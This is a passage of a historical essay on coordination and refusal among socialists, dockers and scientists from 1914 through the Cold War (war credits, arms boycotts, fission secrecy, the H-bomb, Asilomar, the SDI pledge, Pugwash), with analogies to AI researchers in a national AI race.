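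Two days later the SPD's deputies met and voted 78 to 14 to support war credits, the loans that would pay for the war, according to Mühlhausen's *Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD)* (2015). Party discipline obliged the fourteen to vote with the rest, so on 4 August the SPD supported the credits unanimously in the Reichstag, the German parliament. Haase had to read out the party's statement, though he had been one of the fourteen. Niemann, in *Die Debatte um Kriegsursachen und Kriegsschuld*, attributes most of the text to other deputies, including Eduard David and Philipp Scheidemann.

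The statement, which appears in *The Socialists Support the War (August 4, 1914)* from German History in Documents and Images, blamed the war on imperialist policies. It said the deputies were voting on how to defend the country, not for or against war, and warned of a victory for "Russian despotism". It also claimed to agree with the International, which had always recognised a nation's right to defend itself. A French socialist who read the news would not have known that fourteen German deputies had wanted to refuse.

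That minority grew in the SPD's internal votes to 17 members by November 1914, 36 by August 1915 and 44 (against 66) by December 1915. Karl Liebknecht became the first to vote against war credits in public, in December 1914, and the party split in 1917, but this opposition came far too late to prevent the war.

### The other parties, and Zimmerwald

French socialists also voted for war credits on 4 August. Guesde, who had called a strike treason, joined the war cabinet later that month. In Britain, Labour leaders opposed war until the government declared it, as the Marx Memorial Library's *Socialist Support for the War* recounts. By the end of August the Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress had promised not to strike during the war and were helping to recruit soldiers. Hardie and a minority around the Independent Labour Party still opposed the war.

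Russia's Social Democratic deputies refused to vote for war credits and walked out of parliament. The government arrested the Bolsheviks among them that November, tried them for illegal anti-war activity and exiled them to Siberia. Serbia's two socialist deputies voted against war credits even though Austria-Hungary had attacked their country. So solidarity held in some places, but not in any where it could have stopped an army.

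In September 1915, 38 socialists from eleven countries met secretly in the Swiss village of Zimmerwald. French and German delegates declared together that this was not their war. The conference's manifesto, translated by Riddell (2015) in *1915*, said that socialists could no longer stand by passively and called for peace without annexations. It also criticised votes for war credits, but the German delegates Georg Ledebour and Adolph Hoffmann insisted that this did not oblige anyone to vote against them, according to *Zimmerwald Left*. The political scientist Yves Collart thought the delegates did not necessarily represent even the left wing of the movement, because who came depended largely on personal contacts and practical circumstances.

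Zimmerwald proved that opponents of the war could still cooperate across the front. It did not shorten the war, which lasted three more years.

### Why solidarity broke

Mulholland argues that the socialist parties in 1914 were applying an old principle, that socialists should defend their country against attack, whereas the usual explanation had long been betrayal by the leaders. It was hard to tell attacker from defender in this war, so each party could find a reason to think its own side was defending itself. Bethmann Hollweg encouraged this in Germany by making sure that Russia looked like the aggressor, because he knew that many German socialists hated the tsar's regime.

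This explains much, including how sincere internationalists could support opposite sides. It does not explain why Serbia's socialist deputies voted no even though no socialists had a better claim to be defending their country.

Perhaps the Serbian party could risk opposing the war because it was tiny. The SPD had about a million members and 110 of the 397 seats in the Reichstag, and it owned newspapers and offices across the country. The Belgian socialist Hendrik de Man remembered that in Brussels the delegates most worried about their organisations talked less about the war's other horrors than about closed offices, censored newspapers and the army taking the party's delivery vans. The danger to the SPD was real, since on 29 July the Kaiser wrote that he would have the leaders arrested if the protests continued. Mühlhausen points out that the SPD also hoped its loyalty would earn it the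 political recognition it had long been denied.

Fear of repression and hope of acceptance both favoured a yes vote, so the German evidence cannot show which mattered more. Russian socialists faced harsher punishment and still refused, which suggests that the German party's stake in the existing state mattered at least as much as its fear. This inference is tentative because there are so few parties to compare.

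The patriotism of ordinary members explains the collapse of 1914 less well than it used to seem. Photographs of cheering crowds that August suggested that German workers welcomed the war. Historians have since come to treat this as largely a myth, according to *August 1914 and the myth of general enthusiasm for war* (2014), an article on WSWS, a Trotskyist website with an obvious interest in that conclusion. Better evidence is that some 60,000 people attended an anti-war rally in Berlin on 27 July, and that Scheidemann, who supported the war, later wrote that the vast majority of people had opposed it.

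Haupt suspects that the wave of nationalism came mostly after 1 August, once the parties had failed, and was more a consequence of the collapse than its cause. Even so, people who dreaded the war were not necessarily ready to strike against it. Strikes had become less frequent since 1913, and Kautsky saw no sign in late July that Austrian workers would protest. Wegner, in *Die Antikriegsproteste der deutschen Arbeiter und die SPD-Führung*, warns that German workers left few letters or diaries, so nobody can say with much confidence what most of them felt.

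That leaves Guesde's objection that workers who struck alone might hand victory to the enemy. Mulholland cites a 2003 article in which Francisco Herreros asks whether chauvinism or a dilemma of this kind caused the collapse. The situation looks like an assurance game between French and German workers, and neither side could check what the other would do. The last SPD envoy to Paris arrived on 1 August, as both countries were mobilising, and his visit produced no agreement.

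The records suggest too much trust among the delegates rather than mistrust. The Spanish delegate reported that his colleagues left Brussels convinced the International would do its duty, though they had agreed on nothing in particular. Better relations between the French and the Germans might not have been enough. Over lunch in Brussels, Haase told a French delegate that the SPD's position would be simple if only France were involved. "But there are the Russians," he added. To reassure the Germans, someone would have had to guarantee that the Russian army would stay at home. The Russian labour movement had just staged large strikes, but it lived under a police state and could not give that guarantee.

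The collapse of 1914 probably happened mainly because the parties had no plan and believed their own countries were fighting defensive wars, and each problem made the other worse. A party that had promised a specific action by a specific date would have found it harder to decide, within a week, that its own country's war was the exception.

### Boycotts that held

In May 1920, while Poland was fighting Soviet Russia, dockers in London discovered that a cargo ship, the *Jolly George*, was to carry munitions to Poland. They refused to load it, and the coal workers refused to fuel it. The dockers risked their pay and possibly their jobs, but their union supported them. Within a week the owners took the weapons off and the ship sailed.

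That August the Red Army approached Warsaw and the British government threatened to intervene. The Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress set up a Council of Action and threatened a general strike, and about 350 local councils formed to organise it. Britain stayed out of the war. It is less certain how much credit the councils deserve, because Prime Minister David Lloyd George was reluctant to fight another war and the Poles soon drove the Red Army back without British troops. The dockers' success is easier to establish because the weapons were on the quay.

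The next case began in March 1974, when Bob Fulton, an inspector at the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, recognised engines from the Chilean air force's Hawker Hunter jets. Jets of that type had bombed the presidential palace in Santiago during the military coup six months earlier. Fulton refused to work on the engines, his fellow shop stewards backed him, and the factory stopped servicing them. The men could have been fired for refusing an instruction, but with the union's support they kept their jobs.

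The engines sat in crates outside the factory until August 1978, when lorries took them away at night. A small group of workers had kept several engines from the Chilean air force for about four years. In the documentary *Nae Pasaran* (2018), Chileans who lived through the period describe a wider effect on the air force and on political prisoners, but they were speaking four decades later, and the dictatorship lasted until 1990.

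In a third campaign, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has tried since 1948 to end the use of flags of convenience. A ship sails under one when its owner registers it in a foreign country, often to avoid taxes, safety rules or union wages. ITF inspectors board these ships in port and ask the owner to sign an agreement on pay and conditions. If the owner refuses, dockers may decline to handle the ship where the law allows, and every day of delay costs money. Seafarers from poor countries, who could easily lose their jobs for striking alone, benefit from the bargaining power of dockers in rich countries.

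More than 10,000 ships now sail under ITF agreements, and inspectors recover tens of millions of dollars in unpaid wages each year. The federation has faced lawsuits over its campaign. In the *Viking* case of 2007, the European Court of Justice held that industrial action of this kind could unlawfully restrict a company's freedom to do business in another member state unless it was justified and proportionate. The campaign has improved conditions for seafarers but failed in its original aim of abolishing flags of convenience, and most of the world's merchant tonnage is now registered outside the owner's country.

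The most recent case is from Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille. In June 2025, during the war in Gaza, dockers from the CGT union refused to load a container of about 14 tonnes of metal links for machine-gun ammunition bound for the Israeli port of Haifa. They agreed to load the rest of the cargo, so the refusal required little sacrifice from them, and the ship left without the container. The French defence minister said that the links were for re-export and not for the Israeli army. Similar shipments had reportedly left the same port earlier that year. The refusal stopped one delivery but did not change France's export policy or noticeably affect the war.

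### What separates the two groups

| Case | Whose conflict | What the workers controlled | Main risk | Did a rival's workers have to act too? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Their own country's war | Factories and railways, if very many people struck | Arrest, banned parties, military law | Yes, at the same time | No restraint |
| *Jolly George*, 1920 | A foreign war that Britain was supplying | The loading and fuelling of one ship | Lost pay or work | No | Weapons taken off |
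| East Kilbride, 1974–78 | Repression in Chile | Engines inside their factory | Dismissal | No | Engines unserviced for about four years |
| Flags of convenience, since 1948 | A dispute with shipowners | A ship's time in port | Lawsuits | No, though crews and dockers cooperated | Better pay, but the flags spread |
| Fos-sur-Mer, 2025 | A foreign war | One container | Discipline or legal action | No | One delivery stopped |

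The boycotts differ from 1914 in almost every column, so the table cannot show which difference mattered most. It also includes only boycotts that people remember. Many others probably ended when managers found replacement workers.

Still, the last question seems the most important. It matters more than courage or organisation because it determines whether a person who acts alone does some good or could do serious harm. The workers at East Kilbride did not need Chilean mechanics to join them. If they had misjudged what others would do, at worst they would have lost their jobs and Chile would have got its engines back. But a French worker who struck alone in 1914 might have helped a German army reach Paris.

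The groups also differed in whether they controlled a bottleneck. A few dozen people can hold up a ship, but stopping a mobilisation would have taken railwaymen and munitions workers across several countries. Legal risk is a less clear difference. Russia's Bolshevik deputies were exiled to Siberia for illegal anti-war activity that did not stop the war, while the dockers at Fos achieved their aim at much lower risk.

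The boycotts were also easier to carry out. Each withheld something from a third party, and none put the workers' own country at a disadvantage against a rival that was still competing, which is what the International had asked its members to do. The Council of Action came closest, because it opposed its own government's possible entry into a war, but Britain was not under attack and would have given up little by staying out.

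### Where AI researchers fit

On the national AI race as a whole, AI researchers are much closer to the socialists of 1914, because their own country is competing. Restraint by American researchers alone could help China, and Chinese researchers cannot organise a matching refusal, much as Russian workers could not guarantee what the tsar's army would do. People on both sides can sincerely believe "If we don't build it, they will", just as people on both sides in 1914 could believe they were fighting a defensive war. Senior researchers also risk losing more than their salaries, including company shares and influence over how their employer behaves, somewhat as the SPD had a million members and 110 Reichstag seats to lose.

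AI researchers differ from the socialists of 1914 in important ways. No government has conscripted them, and in Western countries they can generally resign without breaking the law. They are also few enough to find out what most of their colleagues think. The socialists had six days between the Brussels meeting and the vote on war credits, while the AI race has already lasted years. Unlike the resolutions of 1907 and 1912, a conditional pledge could name the work to refuse, the date and the number of signatures needed for it to take effect. Researchers may run out of time, however, if automated AI research speeds up development or a crisis over Taiwan makes every limit look like surrender.

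Researchers are more like the dockers when they refuse a particular use, such as a contract to choose military targets. Such a refusal does not require colleagues in Beijing to join it, and its success is fairly easy to check. But a model is harder to withhold than an engine in a crate, because the company can copy it, give the task to another team or let the customer adapt it. Fulton knew what the engines were for because he recognised them, whereas someone who improves a general-purpose model's reasoning may never learn who uses it or why. The closest equivalent in AI to a docked ship is a shipment of advanced chips or a half-built data centre, and the people who can hold those up are mostly technicians, electricians and freight handlers rather than researchers.

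## Scientists who halted research or refused weapons work

Researchers can withhold the knowledge that makes a weapon possible, while other workers, such as dockers and electricians, can delay weapons shipments or data centres. Physicists tried to withhold such knowledge in 1939, when only two laboratories were making the measurement that would show whether an atomic bomb was worth attempting.

### Fission, 1939–40

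In January 1939 physicists around the world learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared such a reaction for years, and in 1935 he had proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened when Szilard tried to put this idea into practice.

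On 2 February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French group, that fission might lead to bombs. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Paris but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

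Szilard and Fermi had by then found the same thing. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted a majority vote among three colleagues and asked *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go only to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a competing group in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

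Joliot-Curie refused to withhold publication. He disliked secrecy on principle, but Weart also gives practical reasons. As far as the French knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community, and they could hardly believe that everyone would comply. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and then the funding for nuclear power research. A news report had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had beaten them to the discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already.

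On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The physicist George Thomson warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin. Both countries then started official research programmes.

This was an assurance problem like those described earlier. The Americans would hold back if the French did, but the French did not trust the arrangement enough to join. One refusal was enough to end the arrangement, because nobody can take back a published result.

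The physicists were better at withholding results once war had begun. In early 1940 Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and his superior at Columbia asked him to keep this secret. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Other historians think the error mattered less, because the German army also thought sufficiently pure carbon would cost too much.

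In April 1940 Szilard asked a US government committee to impose secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. That June, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note praising their authors' public spirit. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists who held back results. Both ideas gave physicists a personal reason to comply, in line with Olson's theory.

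Breit's committee succeeded in an easier task than mutual restraint. It kept results from German scientists while American scientists used them to build the bomb.

### Copenhagen, 1941

Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in Germany's uranium project, visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. After the war he said repeatedly that he had come to ask for Bohr's help in getting physicists on both sides to abstain from nuclear weapons work. Robert Jungk's bestseller *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) went further, describing German physicists as conspiring to keep the bomb from Hitler. If true, this would be the boldest known case of solidarity between weapons scientists in warring countries.

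Bohr remembered the visit very differently. Physics Today's *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (2002) quotes letters to Heisenberg that he drafted from 1957 onwards and never sent. In them he recalled that Heisenberg was confident of a German victory and told him that "everything was being done in Germany to develop atomic weapons". The director of the Niels Bohr Archive advises caution in its *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*, because Bohr wrote these drafts at least sixteen years after the meeting and misdated it several times. In *New insights?* (2002), the physicist Klaus Gottstein considers the two men's accounts compatible. Bohr's recollections contain little sign of a proposed pact, though the accounts may be compatible about what each man felt.

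In 1945 the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. After Hiroshima, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the others that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Erich Bagge later called it absurd for Weizsäcker to claim that he had not wanted the project to succeed, and said this was certainly not true of all of them. Two days after the news of Hiroshima, the scientists agreed on a memorandum giving a shared account of their work. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) warns that the surviving transcripts are selective and mostly in translation, so people on every side have found support in them.

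This evidence best fits the historian Mark Walker's explanation that German officials and scientists thought nobody could finish a bomb in time to affect a war they expected to win quickly, and that the scientists did not conspire to withhold one. Jungk later called his own book an example of wishful thinking. Even if Heisenberg meant to propose a pact, Bohr had little reason to believe a man whose government was occupying Denmark, and neither man could have checked whether the other side was keeping to it.

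### Inside the Manhattan Project

Many scientists joined the American bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. *Are you really in a race?* points out that the Nazi government decided in 1942 not to attempt a project on that scale. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, then asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that he had already been shocked in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In response to Rotblat's request, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain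 on Christmas Eve.

In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once the German danger had passed. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and his departure did not noticeably delay it. Colleagues who shared his doubts most often told him they were staying to see whether the theory worked. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in Japan, and others feared for their careers. Because Rotblat was under orders to keep quiet, his example could not influence them when it might have mattered. He had more influence later, as a leader of the Pugwash conferences.

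In June 1945 James Franck, Szilard and five colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government *The Franck Report*, on how to use the bomb. They argued that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start. (The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.) They believed that every great power would want to prevent nuclear war and that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, and proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

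They also argued that if international control was hopeless and an arms race inevitable, America should delay the start of the race by not revealing that the bomb worked, and use the time to build up its own stock of bombs.

Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away. A government committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Its scientific advisers, including Fermi and Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, then wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw Franck's report.

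Szilard next petitioned President Harry Truman, arguing that atomic attacks could not be justified unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. Szilard and 69 others signed in Chicago, and 67 people signed at Oak Ridge before the military stopped the petition there. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it. Groves held the petition until August, and an assistant then filed it as secret without showing it to Stimson or Truman. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that few signers continued in weapons work after the war, since some could not get security clearance and others did not want to continue.

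The laboratory's managers also polled the Chicago scientists that July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes.

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in America to Japanese representatives, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
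| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

In the July 1945 poll of 150 Chicago scientists, the most popular answer was a military demonstration in Japan, which is ambiguous because it could mean bombing a Japanese target. Most voters wanted some kind of warning, but only 19 chose to withhold the bomb from military use altogether. Those who objected tried to persuade the government without threatening to stop work. A strike in Chicago would have achieved little by then anyway, because the laboratory had already done most of its work on the bomb.

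Their campaign had more effect after the war. Members of Franck's committee helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and atomic scientists lobbied successfully against a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy. In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with a committee of scientists to advise it.

### The 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb

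After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, Teller and others wanted an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei and might be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer in the chair, and none supported the programme.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It objected to the bomb because there was no natural limit to its size and it would mainly kill civilians. The committee argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, America could retaliate effectively with its many atomic bombs. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and they recommended studying how to make more fissionable material and speeding up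 work on tactical atomic weapons.

They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six wanted it to renounce the weapon unconditionally, as an example to others. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted it to invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to build the weapon. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, so the pledge could work without inspectors. Their plan addressed the assurance problem, but the government never proposed it to Moscow.

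Three of the five atomic energy commissioners also opposed the bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it, and the defence secretary sent their recommendation straight to Truman. Truman had already made up his mind when a special committee of three officials met him on 31 January 1950. The meeting lasted seven minutes, according to an account from Oxford University Press.

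The advisers' earlier changes of mind cannot have helped them. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Fermi supported work on the Super in 1944, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. Even then he reluctantly thought America would have to build it if the Soviet Union did. Oppenheimer had changed his position too.

Some physicists refused to join the hydrogen bomb programme after Truman's order, and Teller had trouble recruiting. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, turned him down at first but returned to help after the Korean War began. The worst delay was technical, because nobody knew how to make a large hydrogen bomb work until Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design in early 1951. In 1952 the senior science adviser Vannevar Bush urged the government to postpone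 the first full test so that the next president could seek a ban on such tests. The test took place on 1 November, three days before the election.

York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, argued that following the committee's advice would not have endangered the United States. York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government founded to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, so he had no obvious reason to side with Oppenheimer. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and tests its first multi-megaton bomb in November 1955, as it actually did. The United States starts its own urgent programme after seeing a smaller Soviet test in 1953, and reaches the same point between September 1955 and April 1956. In the meantime it has a 500-kiloton atomic bomb. York thought the Soviet bomb would more likely have come years later,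 because Soviet scientists would not have had the American test to spur them on.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His account makes it seem much less likely that Moscow would have followed America's example. It weakens York's argument less, because York already assumed that Moscow would not.

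Oppenheimer lost his security clearance over his advice. At his security hearing in 1954, the government's lawyer quoted the majority's statement that "a super bomb should never be produced" and made him admit that it opposed the whole programme, according to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. His case showed later advisers that they could lose their clearance for opposing a weapon the president wanted.

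### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

Biologists later managed to stop a line of research altogether. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment in 1971 after a colleague objected that the bacterium might escape and infect people.

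In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The US National Institutes of Health supported the request, and Britain's Medical Research Council told its own laboratories to comply. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

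About 140 people, including some from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that became stricter with the risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They also advised against some of the most dangerous experiments. The US government made these ideas conditions of its research grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

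Several things made this halt easier than one in weapons research. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and some of those asking for the pause led such laboratories, so they were giving up their own work. The letter named particular experiments, and its signers promised a meeting within a year. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result and might have lost public funding. A careful laboratory lost little by waiting a few months, as long as its competitors waited too. No government had told these biologists that their country's survival depended on their experiments.

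The halt did not extend to secret work. The Asilomar organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, although the treaty banning them came into force a month later. The Soviet government signed that treaty while greatly expanding its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had helped persuade the leadership to apply the new genetics to weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, and some made disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which Berg's letter had asked biologists not to do. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

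The civilian moratorium did not cause any of this, and breaking it would not have protected anyone. But a foreign colleague who attended the meeting and sincerely agreed could not have spoken for the weapons laboratories, and might not have known what they were doing.

### The pledge against Strategic Defense Initiative money

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. Two years later physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept SDI research money. They argued that a reliable shield for the whole population was technically impossible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race.

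By May 1986 about 6,500 American academic scientists and engineers had signed a pledge to refuse missile defence research. They included roughly 57% of the faculty in the top twenty US physics departments, probably the largest share of an elite research field ever to publicly refuse work on a particular weapons programme. The Soviet government also funded missile defence research, but its scientists were not free to organise a similar pledge.

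SDI's budget still rose from about $1.4 billion in the 1985 fiscal year to more than $3 billion in 1987. Companies and government weapons laboratories received most of the money, and the programme's university office had far more applicants than it could fund. Each year, however, Congress gave Reagan less than he requested. The pledge probably helped members who wanted to cut his requests, because it showed that much of the physics profession doubted the project. But members also had to consider a large deficit and an existing missile defence treaty, and nobody has shown how much the scientists' opposition contributed to the cuts. The Clinton administration closed the SDI office in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and continued research on smaller missile defences under another name.

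Computer scientists also disagreed over SDI. David Parnas, a software engineer and long-time consultant to the US Navy, joined a panel advising on the system's computing in 1985 at $1,000 a day. He resigned within weeks and explained why in eight short essays. He argued that the software would have to work the first time it was used, against weapons and decoys whose behaviour its designers could only guess. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and in a nuclear attack there would be no time to correct mistakes. One essay argued that artificial intelligence would not solve the problem.

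The rest of the panel carried on and concluded that a less centralised design could make the software manageable. Parnas replied that people would still have to trust a system nobody had tested. His resignation did not stop any work, but it moved the argument about software from a closed panel into newspapers and Congress. He was hard to dismiss as a pacifist because he did not object to military work as such.

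Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) helped spread his argument. It had begun in 1981 as an electronic mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, for people worried about the role of computers in nuclear war. From 1983 it also criticised the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme to develop AI for uses such as driverless vehicles and battle management. That programme ended a decade later, mostly because it missed its technical goals. CPSR relied on public argument and did not try to organise a strike. It later worked mainly on privacy and civil liberties, and dissolved in 2013.

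### Does refusal ever stop a programme?

People who defend weapons work often say that refusing is pointless because someone else will do it. These cases support that argument for large state weapons programmes. No government in them abandoned a major weapon because scientists refused to build it. The argument does not hold for all research, though. During the recombinant DNA moratorium, biologists stopped dangerous experiments for months, and they accepted limits when they resumed.

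Replaceability explains some of the failures. Rotblat was one person in an enormous project, and the physicists who signed the SDI pledge gave up money that others were eager to take. It explains the failure to stop the hydrogen bomb in 1949 less well, because Oppenheimer, Fermi and Rabi were as hard to replace as any scientists in the country. They advised against developing the bomb but did not organise a refusal. The programme needed a new idea more than a large staff, so the refusal of a very few people might have delayed it considerably. Sakharov and his colleagues arrived at a similar design a few years later, which suggests that such a delay would not have lasted.

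In 1939 and 1974 the outcome depended more on whether everyone able to do the research would join. Joliot-Curie's group could defeat Szilard's plan on its own. Berg's group faced the same danger, but it had the main funders' support and a plan for ending the pause. The scientists it asked to pause also had little to gain by cheating.

Persuasion and refusal also had effects short of cancelling a weapon. The Chicago scientists lost the argument over using the bomb on Japan, then helped to win civilian control of atomic energy. The SDI pledge and Parnas's essays made an expensive programme harder to defend. These results are weaker than restraint in the sense used here, and some had harmful consequences. Oppenheimer's treatment probably made candid advice rarer, which is a reason to doubt that researchers can always do more good by working from the inside.

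AI researchers would achieve less by withholding publications now than scientists did in 1940, because frontier AI companies already keep many of their most valuable methods secret. A pause on one clearly defined kind of experiment, such as letting an AI system train its successor without human review, would be closer to Berg's request. Company executives would have to take the role that public funders had in 1974, and they have much more to lose by waiting. A pause across borders would also require a way to detect a hidden state programme, and the biologists at Asilomar had no such method.

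## Scientists who advised rival governments together in the Cold War

From the late 1950s, American and Soviet scientists, sometimes working together, looked for ways to detect hidden nuclear tests. Few of them refused to work for their governments. Instead, they tried to persuade both governments that a limit on testing was in their interest and that each could check whether the other was keeping to it.

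### How Pugwash worked

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and nine others, that asked scientists from East and West to meet and discuss how to prevent nuclear war. Two years later, twenty-two scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, at a conference paid for by the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. By 1967 about 430 had attended at least one Pugwash conference. According to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, a small committee chose the guests, often on a personal recommendation. Western organisers tried to include conservatives and people with government connections, to make it harder for critics to dismiss the meetings as a communist front.

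Participants came as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Scientific Russia reports that they met behind closed doors and that journalists learned only at the end which subjects had come up. Participants could therefore try out an idea without committing anyone to it.

Soviet participants had less freedom. The historian Fabian Lüscher found in the papers of the Soviet Pugwash group that the Communist Party leadership approved the delegates and that they travelled with written instructions. The instructions for the 1958 meeting in Canada ran to twelve pages. The first delegation consisted of three scientists and an interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who was also watching the meeting for the KGB. Its leader, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had belonged to the party since 1932. Afterwards the delegates wrote reports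 assuring their superiors that they had defended the official line.

The same people brought foreign ideas to Soviet leaders. In 1958 Leo Szilard, who had tried to keep fission research secret in 1939, suggested private disarmament talks between small groups of American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev put the idea to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with support from the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme, and the party leadership approved it that June. The talks began in Moscow in 1960 and became regular. Topchiev could also discourage the spread of ideas. When Szilard sent Khrushchev a paper accepting mutual nuclear deterrence, Topchiev forwarded it but advised against printing it in the Soviet Union, calling part of it "a cynical price list of cities".

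The most useful route from the Pugwash conferences to the American government was the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Dwight Eisenhower formed in 1957. One of its members, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, attended conferences in 1958 and 1960 and became John F. Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Few other participants had such access, and Eisenhower's adviser doubted that the conferences were worth much.

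### The test ban

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed the public in many countries. Governments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from abroad, but an underground test might be mistaken for an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two usually produce different mixtures of seismic waves. With the instruments of the time, it was often impossible to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake if the tremor was small or distant.

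Government experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and designed a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts to detect nuclear tests. Within months, new American data showed that the network would miss more underground tests than the experts had thought. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in November 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Participants discussed the problem at nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences.

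Personal contact between scientists did not reliably predict what their governments would do. After the Moscow conference of late 1960, Wiesner told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing. Some American senators later accused the Soviet scientists of having lied to Wiesner, though the scientists may not have known what their government would decide.

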